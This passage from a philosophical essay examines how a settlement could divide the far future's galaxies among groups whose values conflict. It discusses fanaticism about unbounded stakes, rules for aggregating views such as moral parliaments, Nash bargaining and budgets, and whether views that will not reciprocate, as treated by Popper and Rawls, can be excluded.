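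Augustine fares worse, because the Donatist does not want to be rescued, and a planner who ignores everyone else's wishes for him has no reason left to rescue him. The rule decides the religious dispute in the liberal's favour, though it looks neutral between moral views. A believer can fairly object that her concern for her neighbour's soul is a claim about what is good for him, not just a preference of hers. The planner has set that claim aside without showing that it is false.

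There is still good reason to ask whether the supposed victims want help, even if the answer is sometimes hard to interpret. Augustine could point to converts who thanked him afterwards. Defenders of slavery also claimed to speak for the people they controlled. One of the excuses Garrison listed was that slaves were better off than they would be as free men.

### Everyone refuses something

Suppose a woman who is proud of her tolerance discovers that her neighbour keeps a billion people in his galaxy to torture them. If she wants him stopped, her own view is intolerant in the sense that matters for bargaining. Almost everyone would want him stopped, and pure indifference to what happens in other people's shares is an unattractive position.

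Lincoln and Augustine both used this fact against opponents who demanded to be left alone but had already accepted laws against others. Lincoln reminded southerners that in 1820 they had voted almost unanimously to make the African slave trade a capital crime, so they too thought that some property claims deserved no respect. Augustine asked whether any Donatist disapproved of the laws that punished pagan sacrifice with death.

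Intolerance alone therefore doesn't show that a view is defective. Anyone who excluded every intolerant view from a settlement would have to exclude the abolitionists, and almost certainly themselves. The strength of a party's objection doesn't separate good refusals from bad ones either. In the bargaining model, Garrison and a committed Nazi might have the same λ, since it measures only how much each hates what the other side does. To tell them apart, we have to look at what they wanted stopped and what they were prepared to do about it. Garrison wanted to free enslaved people who wanted their freedom, and he asked their owners to repent.

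## Views whose stakes have no upper limit

Garrison and Augustine objected to what other people were doing. Someone whose view has unbounded stakes may not object, but her view can still outweigh the others when a planner adds views together, as total utilitarianism did in the example of the Milky Way preserve.

Suppose the planner gives each view a weight, which might reflect how many people hold it or how likely she thinks it is to be true. She multiplies each weight by the amount at stake, adds the results for each policy and picks the policy with the highest total. On one view, which has a weight of 0.001, policy A is better than policy B by 1,000,000. On all the other views, which have a combined weight of 0.999, B is better by 1. The first view adds 1,000 to A's total, and the others together add 0.999 to B's. The planner therefore picks A, although the view that favours it has only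 a thousandth of the weight, and she would still pick A if the other views had a thousand times as much at stake.

With stakes fixed at 1,000,000, a weight below about one in a million protects the majority. If a view's stakes have no upper limit, no weight above zero is low enough, because some possible outcome will always be large enough to offset the low weight. At a weight of 10^−30, for example, stakes a little over 10^30 would override the majority.

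The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) that this result needs very few assumptions. They discuss one person who is unsure which theory of value is true, but the mathematics also applies to a planner acting for many parties. Suppose each view ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average of its numerical scores for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the planner does too, and that she prefers one option to another whenever some view ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her scores are a weighted sum of the views' scores, with every weight above zero. If one view's scores have no upper limit, neither do hers, unless another view with unlimited stakes happens to cancel it out. She will then give up any certain good for a tiny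 chance of a large enough gain, even if she thinks the view that recommends this is almost certainly false.

### The choice of a common scale

Comparing 1,000,000 with 1 requires a common unit, and neither view provides one. Wilkinson points out that a theory such as total utilitarianism usually has no natural zero or unit of value. A utilitarian could multiply all her figures by ten without changing her beliefs or choices, but the planner's sum would change.

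Suppose a linear view has a weight of 0.001, and a satiable view, which reaches its maximum value with just one galaxy, has a weight of 0.999. Supporters of each view would like to control all 20 billion reachable galaxies. If the planner counts one well-used galaxy as 1 on both views, the linear view contributes 20 million to the sum and the satiable view contributes 0.999. If she instead counts the best reachable future as 1 on both views, the linear view contributes 0.001 and the satiable view's contribution of 0.999 is much larger, even though the galaxies and the two sets of beliefs are the same.

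Each scale favours one side. The linear utilitarian can object that the second scale shrinks her claim 20 billion times merely because it was large, and her neighbour can object that the first makes everything he cares about worth no more than one of her galaxies. So when someone reports that a high-stakes view outweighs the others, the result depends partly on the scale they chose, and some rules for combining views would prevent that outcome.

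Rescaling can't do the same for a view with no best possible outcome, because the planner has no maximum value to set to 1. If she divides all the view's figures by a trillion, it will still dominate her decision once the stakes are a trillion times larger. Beckstead and Thomas can therefore reach their conclusion without saying how to compare stakes across theories.

### Linear views and unbounded ones

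Forethought calls linear views unbounded because their formulas set no upper limit on value. But if only 20 billion galaxies are available, nobody can gain more than 20 billion galaxies' worth of value from them. With a weight below one in 20 billion, the linear view would lose the vote above even on the scale that favours it.

Conversely, a view with an upper limit may behave like a linear one. Suppose someone thinks the value of the whole universe has such a limit. Forethought notes that the universe may contain a vast number of other civilisations, in which case anything our descendants do would change its total value very little. A curve that eventually levels off is almost straight over so small a change, so in practice this person would value each extra galaxy about as much as the last.

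Unlimited stakes return when people are unsure how much is reachable. A linear utilitarian might see a one-in-a-trillion chance that physicists have missed something and that 10^30 galaxies are within reach. In expectation, that possibility is worth 10^18 galaxies to her, or fifty million times the 20 billion she is nearly sure of. Almost all the value she expects therefore depends on a scenario she thinks is almost certainly false.

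The payoff could also be infinite. In an example from Wilkinson, a donor has $2,000, enough to prevent one death from malaria. She could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium might support blissful minds forever. The research has the higher expected value even if the chance that her donation makes the difference is 1 in 10^100.

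### Infinite and lexical stakes

With finite stakes, a view with half the weight needs twice as much at stake to have the same influence. Infinite stakes remove this trade-off, since infinity multiplied by any weight above zero is still infinity. If two religions promise infinite rewards for opposite policies, both policies score infinity, and simple addition can't rank one above the other even if one religion has a million times the weight of the other.

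The planner could respond by choosing whichever policy has the higher chance of an infinite reward. But then she would disregard everyone's finite concerns. Suppose one policy has an 11 in 10 million chance of an infinite reward and otherwise produces nothing, while a second has a 10 in 10 million chance of the same reward and otherwise produces a utopia. Beckstead and Thomas show why someone who will trade any finite good for any chance of an infinite one should choose the first policy. If the first delivers the infinite reward whenever the second would, the two are equally good in those cases. In all other cases, the second offers only a finite good, while the first still has some chance of an infinite one.

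Lexical views lead to the same difficulty without any infinite quantities. A lexical view ranks one value above another so strictly that no amount of the lower can make up for any loss of the higher. The lower value affects a choice only when the options are tied on the higher one. The stricter suffering-focused views rank preventing torture above happiness in this way.

If a view holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh an hour of torture, a planner can't weigh the two in a single sum. If she assigns a finite number to that hour, some finite amount of happiness will outweigh it. If she respects the ranking instead, a policy that lowers the chance of that hour by one in a trillion beats everything the other parties want. Policies would very rarely tie on torture, since almost any large decision changes the chance of it somewhere at least slightly. Often nobody could tell whether the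 chance rises or falls, so the planner might be unable to choose at all.

### Fifty thousand small steps

The main argument against ignoring extremely small chances starts from trades that nearly everyone would accept. In Beckstead and Thomas's story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

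| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about one half |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade seems worth making, but anyone who accepts all of them exchanges a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of how to value gambles must be "timid", "reckless" or "non-transitive". A timid theory allows someone to refuse one of the trades, even though it offers a vastly larger prize for a minute increase in risk. A reckless theory requires her to accept them all, and recklessness is nearly the same as expected-value fanaticism. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

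Wilkinson gives a similar argument about saving strangers' lives, but concedes that critics may not mind rejecting one of its steps. The case for fanaticism therefore depends largely on what else someone must accept if she stops trading.

### The price of stopping

The most natural reason to stop is that value has a ceiling. After enough happy years, a huge number of further years might add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas object that this makes people far too cautious about ordinary risks. Suppose 10^10 happy years come very close to the limit. One gamble gives someone that many years if a coin lands heads, and an hour of misery if it lands tails. A second gamble gives her 10^80 happy years for heads, and an hour and one second of misery for tails. She should then prefer the first gamble, because the extra second of misery matters more to her than the extra happy years.

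A view that puts an upper limit on value can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that past generations also lived wonderfully, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. The citizens can either give everyone alive a modest benefit or choose a policy that gives a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy was real. If the past was good, the world is already close to the limit, so benefiting everyone adds almost no value. The citizens may therefore have to choose the policy that helps only if the conspiracy was real.

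Another way to stop is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The simplest version of this rule fails because ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each less likely than the threshold. Someone who ignored every one of them would ignore a 50 per cent chance of ten happy years. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme results of a gamble, except to break ties. But then creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, the rule still requires giving up any guaranteed good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize.

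Wilkinson adds that our intuitions about small chances are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to take 1 per cent risks more seriously, but they are a much weaker guide to odds of 1 in 10^100, which nobody has had the opportunity to learn to judge.

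### Russell's reply

Two of the strongest arguments for fanaticism appeal to events that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a timid theory makes a choice on Earth depend on what happens in distant galaxies. Wilkinson's version is about how much people flourished in the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know little about. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to judge a risky option better than a safe one while she is unsure about that history, even though she knows she would judge it no better whatever she learned.

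In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replies that the principles behind both arguments are false if fanaticism is true. His proof about distant galaxies uses a lottery, W, that depends on flipping a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip creates two happy lives, heads on the second creates four, and the prize keeps doubling. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds as W, but each of their prizes is one life smaller. W is clearly better than either. If distant events never affect which option is better, then W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

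Now suppose the same coin flips decide W in both places, and one extra coin links X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice W's prize. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each keep the odds they had before, but together they always create exactly twice W's prize. The two copies of W create the same total, so they would have to be better than themselves.

Russell concludes that either distant events sometimes matter, or the number of happy lives can't be all that matters. The Indus Valley argument has a similar problem. It assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Russell shows that fanaticism breaks this rule, because it makes some gambles better than every one of their possible results. A person could choose such a gamble and then, however it turned out, wish to swap the result for a new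 gamble of the same kind.

Narrower versions of these principles still support fanaticism. Russell asks why anyone should trust the narrow versions once the general ones have failed, and says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson maintains in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that an argument of this kind survives the objections.

This dispute matters less for people dividing the future than it may seem. Even if fanaticism is correct, it applies to how someone with unbounded stakes should gamble given her own values, and doesn't oblige other people to include her figures in a common sum. Beckstead and Thomas allow that one could reasonably treat their result about weighted sums as an objection to adding theories together in this way.

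### What its holder would do with a share

Suppose someone with unbounded stakes receives a share and can undertake a project that is equally likely to triple its value or destroy it. On average, the project multiplies the share's value by one and a half, so she goes ahead. If she wins, she takes the next such bet for the same reason. After twenty rounds the share is worth about 3,300 times as much on average, but the chance that any of it remains is less than one in a million. She would have no reason to stop, because there is no limit on what she could win, whereas a linear utilitarian would take the same bets only until physics allowed no further gain.

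Beckstead and Thomas describe how a society might behave if it valued any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite good. Its members have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure, correctly, that an infinite payoff is impossible. They could use their vast resources to build a utopia, but they probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite payoffs. Each failure makes them more confident that the research is hopeless, but they continue because they never become completely certain.

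People with such views might be hard to recognise before a settlement. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that, for now, the best way to pursue an infinite payoff may be to help civilisation survive and flourish, which people with large but finite aims would also recommend. The two groups might work together for centuries and act differently only once each had a share of the future to use.

If people with unbounded-stakes views waste their own share of the future, their neighbours may not care, although people born inside that share would have good reason to. The neighbours would care if an experiment put other shares at risk, because someone who thought only about infinite payoffs would not count any finite harm to outsiders as a reason against it. Such a person would also be easy to extort.

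She might still accept a small share. Suppose that all the galaxies together would give her research one chance in a billion of success, and that 1 per cent of them would give it 90 per cent of that chance. Fighting for all of them would risk that 90 per cent to gain the remaining 10, so she should settle for the 1 per cent unless she is more than 90 per cent sure of winning. If she is surer than that, neither the finite costs of war nor any finite payment will change her mind. If the research could succeed only with every galaxy, her view would in effect be all-or-nothing.

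## Admitting every view under a rule that limits its influence

A view with a thousandth of the weight can decide the outcome if the planner adds up everyone's raw scores. Some philosophers would keep that view in the calculation and change the rule for combining it with the others. If the new rule stops any one view from dominating, they see no need to exclude a view for its content.

Most of their work is about one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. She weights each theory by how likely she thinks it is to be right, and wants a sensible way to act on all of them. Rules for doing this could also divide the future among groups of people. But people, unlike theories, can refuse to take part, so a rule for a settlement has to limit each group's influence and still leave the group better off than it would be in a fight.

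### Equalising the spread of scores

One remedy is to rescale each view's scores before adding them. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, report that Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord investigated this idea in 2020 and thought equalising the variance was the most promising approach. Variance measures how widely scores are spread around their average. To equalise it, the planner divides each view's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) across the listed options. Then she applies the weights and adds as before.

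In the earlier case, a view with a weight of 0.001 preferred policy A by 1,000,000 and all the others preferred policy B by 1. With two options, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so dividing by it makes every view's gap 2. The first view now adds 0.002 to A's total, the others add 1.998 to B's, and B wins.

This stops high stakes from dominating, but a majority can still dominate. Suppose the options are the 101 ways of dividing the galaxies between two linear parties in steps of 1 per cent. Each step adds the same amount to one party's rescaled score and takes the same amount from the other's, so the party with more weight gets everything, even if it has only 51 per cent of the weight.

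An all-or-nothing party does much better against a linear one. She gives 100 of the 101 divisions a score of 0, so her scores have a small standard deviation, and after rescaling, her one good outcome is 10.1 points above the rest. Her opponent's best and worst outcomes are only 3.4 points apart, so she wins the whole future with just over a quarter of the weight. If the planner lists the divisions in steps of a tenth of a per cent, she needs less than a tenth of the weight, even though the galaxies and the parties have not changed.

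Options that nobody would choose can also affect the result. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grant-maker torn between a utilitarianism that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. He can fund cash transfers, vegan leaflets or the eradication of a disease. On the paper's figures, giving the two views equal weight and equalising the spread of their scores favours eradication. Then a fourth applicant proposes to inject rats with random chemicals for migraine research. The all-species view gives this a terrible score, which raises the standard deviation of its scores. Equalising the spread now shrinks the differences between that view's other scores, and cash transfers narrowly win.

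Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only across options that can't be improved for one view without becoming worse for another. That removes the rat experiments and every partial share for the all-or-nothing party, since giving such a share to her opponent would make her no worse off. The only options left give her everything or nothing, so both parties' gaps become 2 and the party with more weight wins, however long the original list was. Between two linear parties, all 101 divisions remain, and a bare majority still takes everything.

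### A parliament of views

Newberry and Ord develop an idea that Bostrom suggested in 2006. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its weight. The delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, or agree on a compromise, before they vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

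The imaginary lottery gives even large parties a reason to bargain with small ones, since any vote against them might decide the outcome. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 per cent credence in a view that counts only human welfare, 30 per cent in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in one that bans pork. Pork pie is the best choice under the view she finds most credible, while linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

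A view's delegates can't increase their number by claiming that every decision is momentous. They can only use their votes on the decisions they care about most, and must give something up on others.

Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would notice the deception about the lottery. Parties to a settlement would notice it too, so they would need either a real lottery, which might give a tiny sect the whole future, or an ordinary vote, in which a majority would not need to compromise.

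Parliaments can also produce inconsistent decisions. If three theories have equal weight and rank three options in different orders, majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Deciding issues separately can leave every party with a package it likes less than another available one. Newberry and Ord note that one vote on everything would avoid this, but would be too complicated in practice. A permanent division of the galaxies would come close to such a vote.

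### Bargaining over gains

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. For each possible agreement, the planner takes each party's gain over its fallback and raises it to the power of that party's weight. She multiplies the results and picks the agreement with the largest product. With two parties, A with weight w and B with weight 1 − w, she maximises

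(A's score − A's fallback)^w × (B's score − B's fallback)^(1 − w)

Suppose nobody gets any galaxies without an agreement, and both parties score this outcome as 0. If both parties value galaxies linearly and A, with weight w, receives a share s, the weighted product of their scores is s^w × (1 − s)^(1 − w), which is largest when s = w. Parties with equal weight therefore get half the galaxies each, and a party with a tenth of the weight gets a tenth.

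Multiplying A's stakes by a trillion makes every product a million times larger, because with equal weights the formula takes the square root of each gain. An even split still gives the largest product. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider it an advantage of bargaining that it doesn't require comparing stakes across theories. Two people can make a deal without agreeing on how to compare one's satisfaction with the other's.

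If B is satiable and needs only 1 per cent of the galaxies, the formula gives A the other 99 per cent, and B still gets everything he wants. B loses out only if A has more than 99 per cent of the weight. At 99.9 per cent, for example, A gets 99.9 per cent of the galaxies and B gets a tenth of what he needs.

An all-or-nothing party values a lottery by its chance of winning everything, so against a linear opponent the formula gives it a chance of winning equal to its weight. Linear parties would be as happy with this lottery as with a division. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this indifference against the rule. They doubt that a donor who wants to split his money between poverty and animal welfare would be just as happy to give it all to one cause chosen by a coin toss.

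The formula favours intolerant parties when the fallback is an empty universe. Suppose A has a tenth of the weight and thinks a galaxy controlled by B is nine times as bad as a galaxy she controls is good. Any share below 90 per cent is then worse for her than an empty universe. The formula therefore gives her the first 90 per cent and divides only the rest by weight, which leaves her with 91 per cent. If both parties are this intolerant, every division is worse than an empty universe for at least one of them.

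The result is different when the alternative to agreement is war. In the earlier model, A had a 30 per cent chance of winning and fighting reduced each side's utility by 0.2. If the parties have equal weight, the Nash solution gives A a 30 per cent share when both are tolerant and 39 per cent when only she is intolerant. Her intolerance still increases her share, but by much less.

A bad enough fallback can also give a tiny minority everything. Suppose A has 1 per cent of the weight, both parties are linear, and A would get nothing without an agreement. If failure to agree would hurt B at least 100 times as much as giving up the whole future to her, the formula gives her the whole future. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set out the general condition for such results, and they conclude that bargaining resists domination by unlikely theories better than adding scores does, but not completely. (A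 party might also try to make the fallback worse on purpose.)

In a 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a sum of rescaled scores to bargaining. In the published version (2024), they call the choice between the two an open question.

### Giving each view a budget

Much of this trouble comes from the choice of fallback, which is hard to identify when the bargainers are only theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose one by giving each theory a share of the decision-maker's resources in proportion to its weight. Each theory's imaginary representative spends its share as it likes unless it and another representative agree on something they both prefer. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives the example of a banker who has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities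 and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations, and who should therefore split her donations 60 to 40.

The other rules don't reliably give that answer. Adding up scores usually sends all her money to one cause. Nash bargaining from a fallback of zero splits it 60 to 40 if both theories are linear. But if value under the health theory grows with the square root of money, so that each extra dollar matters less, health gets only about 43 per cent.

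Budgets protect people who are easy to satisfy, but they can also leave resources with someone who has no use for them. If B has half the weight and needs 1 per cent of the galaxies, he keeps the other 49 per cent unless he chooses to give them away. A wants them but can't offer B anything he wants in return.

Trade matters most when the parties would otherwise undo each other's work. In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call "Procreation", Jane is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. If a representative of each theory spends half her money, one half pays for extra births and the other half prevents as many, which has a value of 0 on both theories. Spending all the money on malaria nets has a value of 3 on each theory, so the representatives agree to do that.

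An intolerant party could trade for restrictions in the same way. Suppose A and B have 50 galaxies each, and A thinks each galaxy where B allows some practice is as bad as one of her own is good. If B gave up the practice everywhere, his galaxies would be worth 5 per cent less to him. He would need about 3 more galaxies to agree, and she would be willing to hand over as many as 50. Under the version of the Nash formula that Kaczmarek and colleagues use, which ignores weights once the parties have their budgets, she would give him about 26. Intolerance raised A's share when the fallback was an empty universe, but here it leads her to give away about half of her galaxies.

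Some choices can't be settled by dividing a budget between views. Kaczmarek and two colleagues imagine someone with 10 per cent credence that he should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent credence that he shouldn't. He could hold a lottery between the theories, weighted by his credence in each. Or he could let bargainers representing each theory negotiate in the expectation of a lottery, and then take the option most likely to win it. One of the three researchers finds it plausible to leave such a choice to chance, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Taking the likeliest option means he never pushes the man, but it also means that an all-or-nothing view with a minority of the weight never wins.

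### What each party would receive and accept

The table compares the rules for a party that has a tenth of the weight and faces a tolerant linear majority. The intolerant party minds the majority's galaxies nine times as much as it values its own. The unbounded party is linear and can use only the galaxies that exist. The parliament's results assume a real lottery, and the Nash results assume that the fallback is an empty universe.

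| Rule | All-or-nothing party | Intolerant party | Unbounded party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spread | Nothing or everything, depending on which options the planner counts | Nothing | Nothing |
| Parliament | A 10% chance of everything | A 10% share or chance, or votes to trade for bans | A 10% share or chance |
| Nash bargaining | A 10% chance of everything | 91% | 10% |
| Budgets | 10%, which she could exchange for about a 10% chance of everything | 10%, some of which she could spend on bans | 10% |

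Suppose each of these parties faces the same odds and costs of war as before. The all-or-nothing party would accept any chance of at least 10 per cent, so three of the rules could offer just enough to satisfy her. The intolerant party needs 28 per cent, so she would reject 10 per cent. She would welcome 91 per cent, but the majority would rather fight than let her have more than 50 per cent.

The unbounded party would also accept a tenth if war destroyed enough of what she values. But if war kills a fixed number of people, those deaths are negligible to her beside billions of galaxies, so she needs a share close to her 30 per cent chance of winning. A rule can formally limit a party's influence, but she has little reason to accept a weight far below her strength.

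### Counting the views

If a planner followed whichever theory had the most weight, the result would depend on whether she counted versions of a theory separately. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 10 per cent credence in egoism and 9 per cent in each of ten versions of utilitarianism. She would follow egoism, although she is 90 per cent sure that it is false.

The four rules avoid this if identical copies of a view divide its weight between them. In the Nash formula, for example, multiplying a gain to the power 0.2 by the same gain to the power 0.3 gives that gain to the power 0.5. But if every recognised party gets equal weight, a party can gain more by splitting. A linear party that faces one rival gets half the galaxies, but it gets two thirds if it registers as two parties with the same aims.

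Weighting by population removes that advantage but rewards a movement for multiplying its members. Basing the weights on the population when the parties sign would prevent this, but it would favour people alive at that time. Philosophers writing about one person's uncertainty can avoid the problem because her credences already add up to 100 per cent. A settlement has no such total, so people who distrust one another would have to agree on how to count.

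### What the rules leave out

Bans are harder to handle fairly. Suppose 10 per cent of the delegates in a parliament want to forbid music, 5 per cent love it and the rest don't care. The opponents can trade their votes on other matters for enough support to pass a ban, and the music lovers get no compensation. Budgets are fairer to them, because anyone who wants a ban has to compensate the people who control the other shares. But those people may not be the ones who lose the banned practice.

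Requiring payment for restrictions also treats all restrictions alike. An abolitionist would have to buy each slave's freedom from the slaveholder, and the price would be higher if slavery were very profitable. Limits on what anyone may do with their share could prevent this, but the parties would have to decide which practices to forbid, and so would be judging views by their content, which the rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

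The rules can also fail to reflect real differences in what is at stake. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a person only slightly prefers the taste of meat. She is 60 per cent sure that eating it is fine and 40 per cent sure that it is as bad as cannibalism. Most people would tell her to skip the meat. If eating it and skipping it are her only options, and each view's fallback is the option it ranks lower, Nash bargaining gives her a 60 per cent chance of eating it.

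Bargaining over several issues together solves part of the problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to donate to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She thinks two theories are equally likely to be right. One gives much more weight to the donation, and the other to the killing. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, each theory determines the choice to which it gives more weight, so she kills nobody and funds work against extinction.

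This helps when a view cares more about some issues than others. But it can't show that one party has more at stake overall, because the rules deliberately remove that information. A total utilitarian would say that removing it is a mistake. If 10^45 happy lives are worth more than 10^24, then giving both sides the same influence misjudges their value, even if it looks fair.

This objection is strongest against a person deciding alone. She thinks the utilitarian might be right, but the rule requires her to act as if the size of the possible loss didn't matter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether she should resist high stakes at all. In a settlement, the other parties have an easier reply. They can say that the value the utilitarian places on her galaxies gives them no reason to hand over theirs, without claiming that she is wrong about that value. The utilitarian can sign even if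 she thinks the limit is absurd, just as a seller can accept a price she thinks is too low.

Some of the rules stop working when outcomes have no upper limit. If a view gives some option an infinite score, its scores have no finite spread to equalise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that the scores of the available options are bounded, because otherwise the Nash product may have no largest value. Under a budget rule, the planner can still give such a party a tenth of the galaxies without knowing how she scores anything. The planner would need her scores only to work out fair terms for a trade, and the party might give up almost everything she owned for a slightly better chance of an infinite reward.

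## Excluding views that will not reciprocate

Any settlement that forbids some practices in every share has to judge views partly by their content. Several philosophers have tried to do this without deciding whose religion or theory of value is true. They look at how people treat those who disagree with them, and would give less to people who won't offer others the terms they claim for themselves.

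### Four things a settlement can exclude

Suppose a church with a tenth of the population wants every settled world to obey its law. The other parties could exclude people, by giving the church's members no share and no vote. They could exclude the whole view. Members would then get shares and votes as individuals, but the church's doctrine would have no delegates in a parliament of views and no weight in a planner's formula. They could exclude only the demand for a universal law and let the church bargain over everything else. Or they could exclude a preference, so that the planner ignored the members' wish that outsiders obey but counted everything else they want.

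The planner can refuse a demand, which limits what the settlement can contain. Ignoring a preference instead changes how the planner calculates the shares, and the effect can be large. Under Nash bargaining from an empty universe, an intolerant party with a tenth of the weight received 91 per cent of the galaxies because she so disliked what the majority would do with them. If the planner ignores that dislike, she receives 10 per cent. But she still feels it, and at the odds and costs of war assumed earlier, she would rather fight than accept so little.

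### Popper's condition

The best-known argument for exclusion is the "paradox of tolerance", which Karl Popper described in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He argued that if a tolerant society extends unlimited tolerance to the intolerant and won't defend itself against them, they will destroy both the society and tolerance itself.

Popper thought it would be unwise to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as people could answer them with argument and public opinion kept them in check. But he wanted to keep the right to suppress them by force if necessary, because their leaders might forbid followers to listen to argument and teach them to answer it with "their fists or pistols".

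Popper ends the note more harshly. He writes that any movement that preaches intolerance places itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance should be a crime, like incitement to murder or to the revival of the slave trade. Mounk argues in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* that Popper did not advocate censorship, and points out that Popper barely returned to the topic. That reading fits the beginning of the note better than the end, since a law against incitement can punish speakers even when public opinion keeps them in check.

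Popper's condition depends on what a movement does, so claiming the whole future would not be enough to meet it. He would leave the church alone while it relied on persuasion. But he was writing about a society that can wait and see. The parties to a permanent settlement may have to decide about the church before anyone knows whether argument will fail.

### Rawls on intolerant sects

The political philosopher John Rawls asked in section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) whether an intolerant sect may complain when others deny it equal liberty. He answered that it may not, because a person's right to complain "is limited to principles he acknowledges himself".

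It doesn't follow that others may suppress the sect. Stealing a thief's wallet is still wrong, even though he is in no position to complain. Rawls thought that tolerant citizens may restrict the sect's freedom only when they sincerely and with good reason believe that their own security, or that of the institutions of liberty, is in danger. They need not stand by while others destroy the basis of their existence. But they may not act merely because they dislike the sect's teaching, or because its members would persecute others if they could.

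Rawls also favoured patience, because he expected people who live under just institutions and benefit from them to become attached to them over time. An intolerant sect might therefore lose its intolerance, unless it was very strong from the start or grew too quickly. A sect that has a galaxy to itself is less likely to change in this way, because its children never live under anyone else's institutions. But it might also pose less danger to its neighbours, in which case Rawls's test would give them no reason to interfere.

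### Who is owed a justification

In *Political Liberalism* (1993, expanded in 2005), Rawls asked to whom a government has to justify its power. He observed that free institutions lead people to conflicting religions and philosophies, and concluded that no government can expect everyone to accept the same one. It can still be legitimate if it acts under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse.

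A reasonable citizen, in Rawls's sense, is willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep them if others do. She must think it at least reasonable for others to accept her terms as free and equal citizens, and not because they are weak, manipulated or under her control. Rawls (1997) calls this standard the criterion of reciprocity in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*.

She must also accept what Rawls calls the burdens of judgment, which are the reasons honest and intelligent people disagree. Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently, partly because they have had different experiences. Many concepts are vague enough to leave hard cases open. Some questions have serious moral considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value. Someone who accepts all this can still be certain that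 her religion is true. She only has to admit that a person who rejects it may be neither stupid nor wicked, and she therefore won't use the law to impose it on him.

A totalizing view can pass this test. Rawls thought that Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam could support a constitutional democracy. He made an exception only for fundamentalism. A Catholic who followed Leo XIII in tolerating error only until times improved would fail the test, because she would offer equal terms only while she was too weak to impose her own.

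Rawls writes that political liberalism does not engage with people who see politics as "a relentless struggle to win the world for the whole truth". He thought doctrines that reject democratic freedoms should be contained "like war and disease", but he never explained what containing them involves. He did say that how far to tolerate such doctrines depends on the principles of justice and the actions those principles permit.

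So Rawls excludes whole views only when assessing whether a constitution is legitimate. A theocrat's objection that the constitution permits heresy doesn't count against it, but she keeps her citizenship.

### What unreasonable citizens can still claim

Philosophers disagree about how much protection this leaves her. Jonathan Quong, in *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004), argues that unreasonable citizens keep the normal rights and benefits of citizenship, although nobody owes them a justification they would accept. But he denies that these rights protect the pursuit of unreasonable aims. On his account, members of the church would still be entitled to a fair trial and a fair income, but they could not appeal to freedom of association to defend a campaign to bring outsiders under their law.

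Steiner, in *Unreasonableness and Rights*, objects to the reason Quong gives for such restrictions in his later work. He argues that the justification for forbidding an action is that it violates somebody's rights, and that we need a theory of just distribution to determine what those rights are. A settler who honestly misreads a boundary and mines her neighbour's planet may be reasonable, but she has violated his rights and he can stop her. If a theocrat dreams of conquest but stays within her own share, she has violated nobody's rights, however unreasonable her aims.

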